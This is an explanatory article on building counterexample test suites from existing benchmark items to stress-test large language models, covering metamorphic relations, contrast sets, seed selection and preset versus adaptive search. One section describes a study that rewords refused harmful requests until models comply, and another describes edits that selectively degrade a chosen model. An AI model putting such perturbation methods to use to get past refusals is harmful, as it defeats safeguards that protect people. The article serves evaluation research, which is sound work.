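# Building counterexample test suites from existing tests to stress-test large language models

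## What a counterexample test suite is

A counterexample test suite is a set of test questions made by altering an existing test's questions to try to contradict a stated claim about a large language model. The claim might be that the model can solve simple price problems, or that it can tell a friendly review from a hostile one. People believe the claim because the model did well on the existing test. The altered questions help them find out whether the good score came from the ability itself or from something narrower, such as familiarity with certain wording. Software testers and builders of language benchmarks (standard sets of questions with known answers) have each worked out parts of the method, which has no settled name.

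The example below is invented. The answer to its original question is £8, because twelve pens make four packs of three. Suppose the model gets that right.

| Version | Question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Pens come in packs of three at £2 a pack. What do 12 pens cost? | £8 |
| Reworded | A shop sells pens in threes, and each pack costs £2. How much would you pay for 12 pens? | £8 |
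| Irrelevant fact added | Pens come in packs of three at £2 a pack. Notebooks are £5 each. What do 12 pens cost? | £8 |
| New rule added | Pens come in packs of three at £2 a pack, and every fourth pack is free. What do 12 pens cost? | £6 |

The original question is the *seed item*, the three altered ones are *variants*, and the model under test is the *target model*. Different wrong answers suggest different faults. If the target model answers £13 to the notebook question, it has probably added an irrelevant number. If it answers £8 to the last question, it has probably ignored the clause about the free pack, perhaps because the rest looks like a standard exercise. A suite needs both edits that change the correct answer and edits that don't, because if no edit changed the answer, a model that ignored everything new in the question would get full marks.

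### The five steps

Before making any variants, the testers write a *guidance policy*, which specifies which seeds to alter, how to alter them, what answer to expect afterwards and what counts as a failure. For the notebook variant, the policy could be "take each price problem, add one sentence giving the price of something the question does not ask about, expect the same answer, and count any other final figure as wrong". If the testers fix these rules before they see any of the target's outputs, the policy is a *preset policy*. In *adaptive search*, the choice of the next variants depends on the target's outputs.

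Next they make the variants, then check them in a separate step because errors in the edits are easy to miss. For example, if the added sentence had said that the shop also sells single pens at 50p, twelve pens would cost £6 bought singly, and a model that correctly used this cheaper option would be marked wrong.

The fourth step is to run the target on both the seeds and the variants, under the same instructions and settings. Its output on the seed usually serves as the *baseline output*. Without it, testers learn little from a wrong answer to the notebook question, since the target might have failed the plain pens question too. The last step is to compare the output on each variant with the baseline. A variant that automatic scoring marks as failed is only a *candidate failure*. It becomes a *confirmed counterexample* once someone has checked that both the variant and the failure are real.

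### What one counterexample refutes

The claim that a model always gets a certain kind of problem right is false if there is even one confirmed counterexample, however many other problems of that kind it gets right. One counterexample does not disprove the weaker claim that the model is right 99 times in 100.

The failure rate on a counterexample suite doesn't estimate how often the model fails in use. If 30 of 200 variants are confirmed counterexamples, the target failed 15% of those variants, which someone wrote because they expected the model to have trouble with them. Shoppers asking ordinary questions about pens may meet far fewer failures, or more if the testers missed the kind of question the model handles worst. Estimating how often the model fails in use requires a sample of the questions people actually ask it.

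A counterexample also has to be a case the claim covers. A wrong answer to the free-pack question counts against "the model solves simple price problems" only if a problem with a discount is still simple, and people will disagree about that once they know the result. This is much of the reason for writing the claim down before testing.

Passing a counterexample test suite is weaker evidence than failing one. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) say their edited test items have "solely negative predictive power": a failure shows that the model has not mastered the task, but a pass cannot show that it has, because nobody can write out every question close to a seed. They add that the original test has the same limit.

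### Where the right answer comes from

It is easy to work out the answer to one simple arithmetic problem, but a thousand variants need a thousand answers, and a summary or a translation may have no single right answer. Software testers use the word *oracle* for whatever decides whether an output is right, such as an answer key, a program or a rule. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues trace the term to a 1978 paper by William Howden and define the oracle problem as the difficulty of telling correct from incorrect behaviour for a given input. By the time of their survey, programs had become very good at generating test inputs, but this didn't determine what the outputs should be.

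Language models make this worse. In *From Untestable to Testable*, the software researcher Valerio Terragni (2026) lists four reasons: outputs are open-ended, several responses may be acceptable, small changes in context matter a great deal, and the same input can produce different outputs on different runs. Human labellers may disagree about what "correct" means. Failures can also be rare and subtle, so a serious test may need millions of inputs, too many to label by hand.

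One way around the problem predates language models. Testers habitually study the test cases that reveal an error and set aside the ones that pass, which Chen, Cheung and Yiu thought wasteful. In *Metamorphic Testing* (1998), they proposed assuming that the program still has an error and building new tests from the ones it passed.

One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. In a large network, it is very hard to check that a route is the shortest. But if every link runs both ways, the distance from *x* to *y* must equal the distance from *y* to *x*. The tester runs the program in both directions, and if the distances differ, there is an error, even though nobody knows the true distance.

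Chen and colleagues tested a faulty equation-solving program on three simultaneous equations in three unknowns. It returned (0, 0, 1/3), which is correct. Then they swapped the second and third equations. This doesn't change the solution, but the program reported that there was no solution. The obvious check, substituting the first answer back into the equations, would not have exposed the fault, because that answer was right.

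The rule behind each of these tests is a *metamorphic relation*: it fixes how the output should change, or stay the same, when the input changes in a given way. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, define it as an implication. For a system *f* and two or more inputs,

Rᵢ(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)), with n ≥ 2.

Here Rᵢ is a relation between the inputs and Rₒ is a relation between the outputs. Whenever Rᵢ holds, Rₒ should hold too, and a test fails when Rᵢ holds but Rₒ does not. In the pen example, x₁ is the seed and x₂ is the variant.

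- A relation that keeps the output: if x₂ is a rewording of x₁, then f(x₂) = f(x₁). The price stays at £8.
- A relation that changes it: if x₂ adds "every fourth pack is free" to x₁, and the number of packs is a multiple of four, then f(x₂) = ¾ f(x₁). The price goes from £8 to £6.

The condition about multiples of four matters because a buyer of five packs pays for four, which is four-fifths of the full price rather than three-quarters. Mathematical software offers cleaner cases, such as the sine function used in *MR-Adopt* (2024), a paper on automating such tests. Changing the sign of the input must change the sign of the output, so a tester can catch a faulty sine program without knowing the sine of any number.

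Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use a somewhat wider definition in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, a survey of 93 studies. In their definition, a relation covers inputs and outputs together, and a new input may depend on an earlier output. They stress that a metamorphic relation is a *necessary* condition for correctness, so a violation indicates a fault. An incorrect system may also satisfy the relation, for example by giving the same wrong answer, £9, to both the seed and the rewording.

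How often does that happen? Cho and colleagues ran about 560,000 groups of related inputs, using 36 relations, through three models: GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2. They used datasets that already had answer keys, which let them compare the two kinds of oracle. In about 27% of the groups the relation held although the model's answer to the seed was wrong. In about 11% it was the other way round: the key marked the seed answer as right, and the relation broke. That second group is where a counterexample suite earns its keep, because the original test records nothing amiss there. (Not every break is a real fault. When Cho and colleagues went through a sample of violations by hand, they judged 62% of them genuine.)

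Someone who starts from an existing test suite has an advantage over the testers Chen and colleagues had in mind, because the seeds usually come with an answer key. The relation between a seed and its variant then gives the variant's correct answer, so nobody has to solve each variant afresh. If the seed's answer is £8 and the edit is a rewording, the variant's answer is also £8, and a model that answers £9 to both gets both wrong.

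### CheckList and contrast sets

Two papers from 2020 made this way of testing mainstream in language research. Both criticized held-out accuracy, the share of correct answers on items kept out of training but usually drawn from the same collection as the training items. The models in both papers are small by present standards, and most were trained for a single task, so the figures are dated, but the reasoning has held up better.

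*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) argues that held-out test items often omit many cases and share the biases of the training items, so a model that has learned those biases does well on both. It also argues that a single accuracy percentage doesn't show where the model fails. The paper proposes CheckList, a grid whose rows are abilities, such as handling negation, names or the order of events, and whose columns are three types of test. A minimum functionality test is a set of simple sentences with known labels, often generated from a template. An invariance test changes something that should not matter, such as the name of a city in a tweet about an airline, and checks that the predicted sentiment stays the same. A directional expectation test changes something that should matter. For example, after the tester adds "You are lame." to the tweet, the predicted sentiment must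 not become more positive. Ribeiro and colleagues took the idea for the invariance and directional tests from metamorphic testing.

A high overall score can hide specific failures, as the results on negation show. Two research models trained to judge film reviews were right on 91.5% and 93.9% of the held-out sentences that contained a negation. Ribeiro and colleagues then tested them on template sentences about air travel in which a neutral aside separates "I don't think" from the praise. The research models failed 74% and 30% of these, and three commercial services failed nearly all of them. The switch from films to airlines may explain some of the research models' failures, but it is unlikely to explain those of commercial products sold for general use.

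They also tested the method with people. Eighteen participants, in three groups of six, had two hours to find faults in a model that detects duplicate questions. Those who worked unaided found an average of 2.2 bugs they rated worth fixing. Those who had a list of abilities to test found 5.5, and those who also had templates found 6.2. The groups were small, but most of the gain seems to have come from the list, which mildly supports writing down what to look for before starting.

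Gardner and colleagues attribute the weakness of held-out accuracy to what they call systematic gaps. They cite earlier work on SNLI, a dataset in which a model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another. In SNLI, the word "cat" almost never appears in pairs where the second sentence follows from the first. A model can learn to treat "cat" as a sign that the second sentence doesn't follow, and this shortcut will raise its score on a test set with the same gap. Collecting more items in the same way would reproduce the gap. So Gardner and colleagues recommend that a dataset's creators make small edits to items from its test set, usually changing the right answer, without looking at any model's outputs. An item's edited versions form its *contrast set*. Their main score is *contrast consistency*, the share of sets in which the model gets every item right, including the original.

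Gardner and colleagues' most telling case is a parser, a program that works out the grammar of a sentence. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase starting with "with" belongs to "talks". If the phrase is changed to "with great urgency", it belongs to "demanded". The parser had scored 95.7% on a standard benchmark, yet it got both sentences right in only 17.3% of 150 such pairs. Gardner and colleagues concluded that it was attaching "with" to whichever earlier word was more strongly associated with it, almost regardless of what came after. Ordinary test sets contain few sentences of this kind, and the benchmark score had not revealed the problem.

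The models did worse on the contrast sets than on the original items in all ten datasets that Gardner and colleagues edited, by 4.6 to 25.7 points. To check whether the edited items were simply harder, the researchers took the test themselves on four of the datasets, leaving out the people who had written the edits. On film reviews, they scored 94.3% on the originals and 93.9% on the edited versions, while the model's score fell by nearly ten points. On Quoref, a set of questions about who or what a passage refers to, the human score also fell, from 95.2% to 88.4%. The model's score fell by 15 points there, perhaps partly because the edited questions were harder.

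## Writing the policy: the claim, the seed items and the rules

A guidance policy has to specify eight things before anyone runs the target model on a variant: the claim, the seeds, the permitted edits, the expected answer after each edit, the number of variants per seed, the validity checks, the failure criterion and the stopping rule. If testers leave one of these open, they will have to decide it after seeing the target's answers, when they know which choice gives the more striking result. Here is a short policy for the pens question, whose original answer is £8.

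| Part of the policy | Entry for the pens question |
|---|---|
| Claim | The target model gives the right total for shop problems that need up to four steps of arithmetic, including problems with discounts. |
| Seeds | This question and 49 others about goods sold in packs, picked at random from the original test, whether or not the target gets them right. |
| Permitted edits | A: reword the question. B: add one sentence giving the price of something the question does not ask about. C: add "every fourth pack is free". |
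| Expected answer | After A and B, the seed's answer. After C, the price of a pack times (n − ⌊n/4⌋), where n is the number of packs. |
| Variants per seed | Three, one for each edit. Run the seed and each variant five times. |
| Validity checks | Two people who have not seen the target's answers solve each variant. Drop it if either of them gets something other than the expected answer. |
| Failure criterion | The final figure differs from the expected answer, or there is no final figure. "£8" and "8 pounds" count as the same. |
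| Stopping rule | Stop after 150 variants, however many have failed. |

The symbol ⌊n/4⌋ means n/4 rounded down, which is the number of free packs. A buyer of six packs, for example, gets one free and pays £10. With a formula, the testers can apply edit C to any seed about packs without working out each answer from scratch.

The claim mentions discounts so that a failure on edit C clearly counts against it. The stopping rule is needed because testers who can stop when they like can easily double the failure rate they report. Suppose the true failure rate is 10%. The testers plan to run 100 variants, but they look at the first ten and stop if two or more have failed. They will stop there 26% of the time, and then report a failure rate of at least 20%.

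### LEST, a complete case

In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) applied a policy of this kind, starting with claims and ending with confirmed counterexamples, using a method they call LEST ("LLM Evaluation through Specification-driven Testing"). They took the claims from the system cards for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. System cards are documents in which developers describe a model's behaviour, risks and test results. The study used only the claims about self-harm and mental health, violent and harmful content, and fairness.

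A program picked out 178 statements that might be claims. Three of the researchers read them all and kept 56. They rejected most of the others for describing a plan, a benchmark or an evaluation method without asserting anything about how the model behaves. The researchers then asked whether each claim could be tested just by prompting the model, and whether a refusal or the lack of one would be evidence for or against it.

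| Claims | Number | What happened to the others |
|---|---|---|
| Found in the two system cards | 56 | |
| Testable by prompting | 29 | 18 concerned hidden behaviour or evaluations that outsiders cannot repeat, 6 concerned one component on its own, and 3 allowed no prompt that could settle the matter |
| Testable by whether the model refuses | 11 | For the other 18, compliance with a harmful request would not contradict the claim |
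| Matched with at least one seed | 9 | No seed tested the other 2 |
| Contradicted by a confirmed counterexample | 6 | No counterexample turned up for the other 3 |

The choice of oracle needs care. For example, one documented claim is that the models will occasionally comply with extreme misuse attempts. Someone can test this by prompting, but a model that complies is behaving as described.

The seeds came from SORRY-Bench, a public collection of 440 requests in 44 categories of unsafe behaviour. Moshood and colleagues kept the 97 that fitted their three areas and that a model ought to refuse. They matched a seed to a claim only if at least two of the three researchers agreed that the response to the seed would be evidence about the claim, so a seed about self-harm did not automatically count as a test of every claim about self-harm. By this standard, only 17 of the 29 claims testable by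 prompting had any seeds.

A program then made seven kinds of small wording changes to the seeds, picking both the seed and the change at random and sometimes making several changes in a row. Automatic checks removed variants that were ungrammatical, unnatural, too far from the seed in meaning or too close to it in wording. The program ran five times for 20 minutes each, so the number of variants depended on the computer's speed but not on the models' answers. The researchers then reduced the pool by requiring the variants to differ from one another. The loosest setting they tried left 11,081 variants, and the strictest left 205 from only 48 seeds. They chose a setting in between, which left 1,836 variants from 87 seeds after a final filter. Neither target model had yet answered any of these variants, so the policy was preset.

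Claude Opus 4.8 refused 94 of the 97 unedited seeds, and GPT-5.5 refused 93. A variant counted as a candidate failure if the model complied with it after refusing its seed. Three judge models voted on each response and flagged 312 candidates. The researchers checked each one by hand to see whether the variant still made the harmful request and whether the model had actually complied with it. Only 19 (6.1%) met both conditions.

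About half of the 312 candidates failed the first question because the edit had changed what the request was asking for. In a sample of 150 variants, 89% still had the seed's harmful intent, compared with 28% of the candidates. This is probably because the model has good reason to answer a request that an edit has made harmless, so the spoiled variants collect among the apparent failures. Under a policy of checking only a random sample of variants, this suite would have passed as mostly sound, even though most of its 312 apparent failures were false.

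The 19 confirmed counterexamples are more secure than the finding that they contradict six claims, because that finding depends on what each claim is taken to cover. For example, the claim that Claude Opus 4.8 "does not produce unfair or stereotyped outputs" appeared in a discussion of the model's results on one question-answering benchmark for bias. Moshood and colleagues counted a response containing a list of ethnic slurs as a counterexample, but a reader who takes the claim to be about that benchmark would say it still stands. The researchers often disagreed about which claims a refusal could test. Their agreement was 0.457 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The count of 19 may also be too low, since nobody read the responses that the judge models had passed.

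### A claim without seeds is "not covered"

Twelve of the 29 claims testable by prompting had no seed, so LEST could not have produced failures for them however badly the models behaved. Moshood and colleagues report these claims as "not covered". When a claim had seeds but LEST found no failures, they report "no counterexample observed" and do not call the claim verified. For example, GPT-5.5's card contained 25 of the 56 claims, but only three of them were testable by refusal and only one of those had a seed. Counting the absence of failures as success would have given GPT-5.5 credit for 24 claims that the refusal test never checked.

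The strength of "no counterexample observed" as evidence depends on how many variants were tested. A model that fails 14% of the variants of some kind will still pass 20 of them in a row about one time in 20, because 0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05. A clean run of 20 is therefore decent evidence against a failure rate of 30%, but almost none against a rate of 2%.

Ordinary benchmarks often have such gaps too, and a counterexample suite inherits them from its seed items. In *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026) looked for gaps with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into thousands of features, each with a rough label such as a topic. They recorded which features ten well-known benchmarks activated in Llama 3.1 8B. About 1% of the features, 314 of them, never appeared, including some related to law.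 Most of the others appeared only thinly, while a few, such as English football, appeared throughout. A missing feature isn't always a fault. A judge model rated no more than 35% of these features as relevant to any one benchmark.

### Selecting seeds without creating a drop

A seed that the target already gets wrong can't show a drop, so one option is to keep only the seeds it gets right. Several studies count failures this way. *FLEX* (2025), a benchmark for social bias, scores robustness as the share of originally correct answers that become wrong after the items are edited. LEST also looked only at seeds that the model had refused.

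The target may get a seed right by luck. Suppose it has a 90% chance of getting each of 100 seeds right. The testers run the seeds once and keep the 90 or so it gets right, so its accuracy on the kept seeds is 100% by selection. If they run those seeds again unchanged, they should expect 90% accuracy. If they made a harmless edit before the second run, the edit would appear to cause that ten-point drop.

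Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Its size depends on how the target's luck is spread over the seeds. If p is the chance of a right answer on a seed, and E stands for the average over all the original seeds, the expected accuracy when the testers rerun the kept ones is

E[p²] / E[p].

If the target scores 75% on a test and every seed has p = 0.75, the kept seeds will score 75% on the second run, a false drop of 25 points. If the target instead always gets half the seeds right and has a 50% chance on each of the rest, the formula gives 0.625/0.75, or 83%, a false drop of 17 points. The false drop disappears only if, for each seed, the target is always right or always wrong.

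Models can be much less consistent than that. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026) uses 200 multiple-choice questions to test models that operate a scientific simulator. GPT-5.1 answered each question four times under the same conditions. It got 42 right every time and 40 wrong every time, but its results on the other 118 (59%) changed from run to run. This variation was hard to see in the overall score, which had a standard deviation of only 4.1 points between runs. Using a simulator involves many steps at which two runs can diverge, so a model would probably be more consistent on the pens question.

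Zhang and Long (2026), in *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, measured the false drop directly in coding agents. They reanalysed a benchmark in which agents attempt tasks with and without "skills", which are folders of instructions that an agent can consult. Each agent had at most three runs of each kind per task. Zhang and Long set one run of each kind aside and used the rest to select the cases in which the agent scored at least 80% without skills. Adding skills seemed to lower the pass rate by 16.1 points on the runs used for selection, but lowered it by only 0.5 points on the runs set aside, a change indistinguishable from zero.

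They also picked out the cases in which skills had seemed to do harm. On the runs they had set aside, the average loss in those cases shrank from 56.2 points to 9.9, with a 95% interval of 2.7 to 16.8, which excludes zero. A fresh run therefore removes only the part of an effect that came from picking the cases, which here was most of it.

The same remedy works for seeds, with one set of runs to choose them and a new set to measure the baseline. Stricter selection is not enough without the new runs. As Zhang and Long point out, an agent that passes 70% of the time will pass three times in a row 34% of the time. Even ten right answers out of ten don't prove much by themselves, since a target with a 90% chance of answering a seed correctly will get all ten right 35% of the time.

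*What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026), a study of what changes when a company moves from one commercial model to another, piloted eleven public tests, using 30 items from each, three models and ten runs per item. It used these runs only to decide which tests to adopt and excluded them from the main analysis. The study was looking for changes in both directions, so it sought tests with many items that at least one model answered correctly between 10% and 90% of the time. For a counterexample suite, seeds that the target consistently answers correctly are more useful, because a wrong answer on a variant is then hard to attribute to chance.

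The pens policy avoids the problem by keeping every seed, whether or not the target gets it right. However, this includes seeds on which the target's score cannot fall. In 58% of the cases that Zhang and Long examined, the agent had failed every run without skills, so the skills could not have made its score worse. A suite full of seeds like that will show a small average drop even if the edits greatly lower the score on the others. Testers who expect many such seeds would do better to select seeds using separate runs.

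### Preset policies and adaptive search

The LEST program finished all its variants before either model answered one. In an adaptive search, by contrast, if adding the price of notebooks doesn't make the target model answer wrongly, the tester tries the price of pencils, then a price equal to that of a pack of pens, and continues until the target gets one wrong. The tester can be a person, a program or another language model.

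The more attempts there are, the more failures will turn up by chance. Suppose the edits do nothing at all, but the target slips on 5% of its runs. With one variant per seed, 5% of the seeds will appear to break. With 20 variants per seed, the share with at least one failure is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%,

and with 50 it is 92%. A preset policy with 20 variants per seed gives the same 64% if the testers count every seed with a failure. But they also have the results of all 20 variants, and over those the failure rate is still 5%. An adaptive search that stops at the first failure leaves a different number of attempts for each seed, and each attempt depends on the ones before it. The testers can count the failures they found, but there is no fixed set of variants for a failure rate to describe.

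The sum matters for LEST, which had about 20 variants for each seed that had any. In 167 model-seed pairs, the model had refused the seed and the suite held at least one variant of it. The 19 confirmed counterexamples came from 11 of these pairs, or 6.6%. If the models complied with unedited seeds about once in 300 tries, 20 tries per pair would produce the same 6.6% even if the edits had no effect. Moshood and colleagues partly address this by running all 312 candidate variants four more times. By the judge models' count, about 80% of the new responses were again compliant, far more than if the original responses had been one-in-300 flukes. But most of those 312 were not real failures, and the study reports no reruns of the unedited seeds. A model might have refused a seed the one time it was asked but complied half the time if asked again. Rerunning the seed ten times for each of the 11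 pairs would have taken 110 queries and largely settled the question.

Reruns can confirm individual failures found by an adaptive search in the same way. If a variant failed only because of a slip that happens 5% of the time, the chance that it fails three fresh runs in a row is about 1 in 8,000. If it does fail all three, the tester can be confident that the variant really breaks the target, but still not about how common such variants are.

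A serious objection to preset rules is that they miss rare failures. If one variant in 10,000 would break the target, a suite the size of LEST has only a 17% chance of containing at least one. A preset policy also contains only the edits its writers thought of, and the writers of a model's safety training may well have thought of the same ones.

Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) argue in *Dynabench* for letting the target's answers guide the search. Dynabench is a website where people try to write examples that a model gets wrong and other people get right. For systems that do critical work, they argue, the average case is much less interesting than the worst one. They cite ANLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, whose items people wrote while a model answered them. Models that scored over 90% on ordinary tests of the same skill could not get above 50% on ANLI's later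 rounds. In those rounds, fewer than one attempt in ten produced a verified error, even though the writers got immediate feedback on each attempt, which a preset rule does not get.

Dynabench also offers some support for starting from existing items. In a task about the tone of reviews, some people edited a real review to fool the model and others wrote a sentence from scratch. The edited reviews used more varied language.

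Adaptive search is better for finding out whether a model can fail at all, and a preset policy is better for estimating how often it fails on a given kind of edit or for comparing models. Testers can also use them in turn. If an adaptive search shows that the target model fails when the notebooks cost the same as a pack of pens, they can write that edit into a preset policy and apply it to 200 seeds that weren't used in the search. The failure rate on those seeds is a fair estimate for that edit. Reusing the seeds from the search would tend to inflate the estimate, because they include the chance failures that drew attention to the edit.

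### Are suites built against one model fair to others?

If testers search for edits that break model A and then test both A and B on the edited questions, A starts at a disadvantage. *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* (Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues, 2025) measured how large that disadvantage can be. The researchers took 285 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and had a program swap words in them until a chosen model got the answer wrong. When the chosen model was Qwen2-7B, its accuracy fell from 74% to 52%. Two other models lost 8 and 9 points on the same edited questions, and Qwen2-7B dropped from first of the three to second. When each of the other two models was the target, it also lost at least twice as much as its rivals.

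The researchers then required the rival models to still answer correctly. With Mistral-7B as the target, its score fell by 13 points, while one rival's score stayed level and the other's rose by two. These are small, old models, and the program could read their internal probabilities, which testers of commercial models usually can't. Still, the result shows that someone could deliberately make a competitor look bad with edits that look innocent.

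Most people who build tests against a model only want harder questions. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) presents its dataset, ANLI, as a challenge even for models not yet designed. In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) argue that building tests this way is a mistake. They say a new model can top the rankings by making fewer errors than the model used to build the test, or merely different ones, because the test leaves out the questions that would expose the new model's own errors. The test also leaves out skills that the first model had already mastered. They add that any imperfect model would fail a test made up entirely of its own mistakes.

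Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) ran an experiment on this dispute in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They used each of 18 models to filter four ordinary tests, removing the items that were easy for that model. Stronger filtering models generally left items that were harder for all the models, as the makers of such tests had hoped. On one test, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after one of the strongest models had filtered it. But the ranking of the models changed with the choice of filter. A model nearly always ranked lower on a test it had filtered itself, often by several places, and never ranked higher. (Some reordering is to be expected when all the scores are close together, between 35% and 45%.) The remaining items were also the ones that human labellers had disagreed about most.

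They found much the same with ANLI. Most models did no better than guessing on its later rounds, but RoBERTa-Large, which people had been trying to fool, did markedly worse.

Test builders still select in this way. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) started with 599 tasks, but leading models did too well on them, so the builders kept only the groups of tasks on which Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lowest. In *ARCH-B* (2026), four models answered 2,200 candidate questions, and the main pool for human review was the 1,013 that at most two of them got right. The builders reviewed these by hand partly because a question that every model misses may be ambiguous or wrong. Selecting with several models is better than selecting with one, and Kiela and colleagues did so for a later round of ANLI to keep the items from fitting one model's weaknesses too closely. But a model that wasn't used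 in the selection may still have an advantage over those that were.

Selecting questions can also favour the models used to select them. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, kept harmful questions that models from at least two of five families had refused, which might inflate those families' scores later. To check, the paper compared 15 models from these families with three from other families on 2,345 questions. The two groups' scores on each question were mostly close, with a lot of scatter in both directions. Three outside models are too few to rule out a bias, especially as they may be weaker or stronger than the rest for other reasons.

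Bowman and Dahl have the stronger argument when it comes to comparing models. The results of a search against one model shouldn't go into a ranking that includes it. One alternative, which Bowman and Dahl suggest, is to search against every model and compare how hard it is to find valid failures in each. This is fair only if each search gets the same effort. The other is a preset policy with the same variants for every model, as in LEST, where neither model's answers had shaped the suite. The LEST suite included variants of 84 seeds that Claude Opus 4.8 had refused, and 6 of those seeds led to a confirmed counterexample. For GPT-5.5 it was 5 out of 83, so these results give no reason to prefer either model.

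## Making counterexamples with fixed edit rules

A fixed edit rule combines an instruction for altering a seed item with a prediction about the answer to the variant. The pens policy contained three such rules, and testers can borrow more. *Metamorphic Relations Catalog For Testing NLP Systems*, by Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, presents an online catalogue of 191 of these rules, called metamorphic relations, and anyone can propose additions. The catalogue covers 24 language tasks unevenly. It has 32 relations for judging sentiment, 20 of them from a single paper, but only one for identifying which words in a text refer to the same thing.

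### Edits that should leave the answer alone

To reword a seed, the tester swaps in synonyms, turns active sentences into passive ones, or translates the text into another language and back. The answer should stay the same. In *Test It Before You Trust It*, Racharak, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, "Can an anchovy born in 2020 survive 25th US census?" and it answered no. When they reworded the question as "Considering an anchovy born in 2020, can it survive the 25th US census?", it answered yes. The second answer is wrong because that census is due in 2030 and anchovies live only a few years.

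The MMT4NL method applies nine kinds of edit. It was tried on 50 chat messages and 50 yes/no questions, with nearly all the edits made by hand. On the yes/no questions, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash passed between 60% and 88% of the tests, depending on the edit and the prompt. When the prompt also supplied the relevant facts, they passed between 64% and 98%.

Some of the reported failures look like faults in the edits. GPT-4o said that Orange County, California, requires airplanes to be "quiet", but not "silent". No airplane is silent, so the model may have been right both times. Whether swapping in a synonym should affect the output also depends on the task. Cho and colleagues point out that changing "great" to "superb" in a film review may raise its sentiment score. If the model only has to choose between positive and negative, the same change should make no difference.

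Typing errors and format changes should also leave the correct answer unchanged. A program can swap neighbouring letters, change capitals or add spaces automatically, but it needs limits. One swap in MMT4NL changed "tired" in "I'm so tired" to "tried", a different word. A sensible rule would reject swaps that produce a real word and leave names and numbers alone.

For a multiple-choice question, the tester can shuffle the options. The correct option stays the same, but its letter usually changes. Suppose the pens question offers (A) £6, (B) £8, (C) £24 and (D) £36, and the tester swaps B and D. The correct answer, £8, is now D. A target that still answers B may be biased towards that letter, or may have learned it from a published copy of the test. A target that always answers B gets the seed question right, but it is right in only six of the 24 possible orders, which is no better than guessing.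 Options such as "both A and B" need rewriting after a shuffle, so it is simpler to leave those questions out.

The last kind of edit in this group adds irrelevant information, such as the price of notebooks, but it can be hard to make sure the addition really is irrelevant. Racharak and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether it would be impossible to seat every Chief Justice of the United States on a Boeing 737, and it answered no. When they changed "Chief Justice" to "female Chief Justice", it answered yes, which they present as a possible sign of gender bias. But the added word was relevant, because the United States had never had a female Chief Justice and so there was no one to seat.

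### Drawing new numbers from a template

A template can turn one seed into hundreds of variants, each with an exact answer. For the pens question it could be:

> {Items} come in packs of {k} at £{p} a pack. What do {n} {items} cost?

The procedure is as follows.

1. Mark the variables. Here they are the item, the pack size *k*, the price *p* and the number wanted *n*.
2. Set a range for each. The item comes from a list of things that shops sell in packs, *k* runs from 2 to 10, *p* from 1 to 9 and *n* from 11 to 60.
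3. Write down the constraints. Here *n* must be a multiple of *k*, because otherwise the buyer would have to split a pack.
4. Write the answer as a formula, *p* × *n*/*k*. Check it on the seed, where *k* = 3, *p* = 2 and *n* = 12 should give £8.
5. Draw a random value for each variable.
6. If the values break a constraint, or repeat the seed or an earlier variant, discard them and go back to step 5.
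7. Otherwise fill in the template, compute the answer and save both. Go back to step 5 until there are enough variants.

For example, a draw of candles with *k* = 6, *p* = 4 and *n* = 30 gives "Candles come in packs of 6 at £4 a pack. What do 30 candles cost?" The answer is £20. If *n* had been 31, the program would have rejected the draw.

With these ranges, the constraint rejects about 78% of draws. Rejecting them takes almost no computer time, but it distorts the suite. Half of the numbers from 11 to 60 are multiples of two and only a tenth are multiples of ten, so packs of two will turn up five times as often as packs of ten. A target that does worse on larger packs will score higher than it should. The testers can avoid this by drawing the number of packs instead and multiplying it by *k* to get *n*.

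The edit rules should also keep the numbers about as large as those in the seed. A target that solves 4 × 2 but gets 37 × 89 wrong has trouble with multiplication, which is a different finding from having memorized the seed.

Templates work for language too, though the template's wording determines the right answer instead of a formula. Racharak and colleagues quote the template "I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}" from CheckList, a grid of tests by Ribeiro and colleagues. It produces complaints such as "I didn't love the flight", and the right label is always negative. Five negations, ten verbs and twenty things would make a thousand sentences, but they would all test much the same skill.

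### Edits that change the answer

Here the tester changes a fact that the answer depends on. The catalogue includes swapping "before" and "after", replacing an adjective with its opposite and adding a "not". Many of these relations require only that the two answers differ, which is a weak test. A target that answers £8 for the seed and £11 after the tester adds the free fourth pack would pass, although the right answer is £6. When the seeds have an answer key, the policy can usually require the exact new answer.

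Negation needs particular care because it doesn't always reverse the answer. Racharak and colleagues changed "would it be common to find a penguin in Miami?" to "would it be not uncommon". Their formula for negation reverses the answer, though their description also allows for the meaning to be "appropriately adjusted". Since "not uncommon" means roughly "common", the answer should still be no. Negation had the lowest pass rates in their yes/no tests, between 60% and 68% when the prompt supplied no facts. It is hard to tell how many of these failures came from the models' confusion and how many from the edits.

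A tester can also make a question unanswerable by deleting a necessary fact or adding another that contradicts it. If the seed becomes "Pens come in packs of three. What do 12 pens cost?", the right response is that the price is missing. If the seed instead gives the price of a pack as £2 in one sentence and £3 in the next, the target should point out the contradiction. A response of "£8 or £12, depending on which price is right" also seems good, so the policy has to specify whether it counts.

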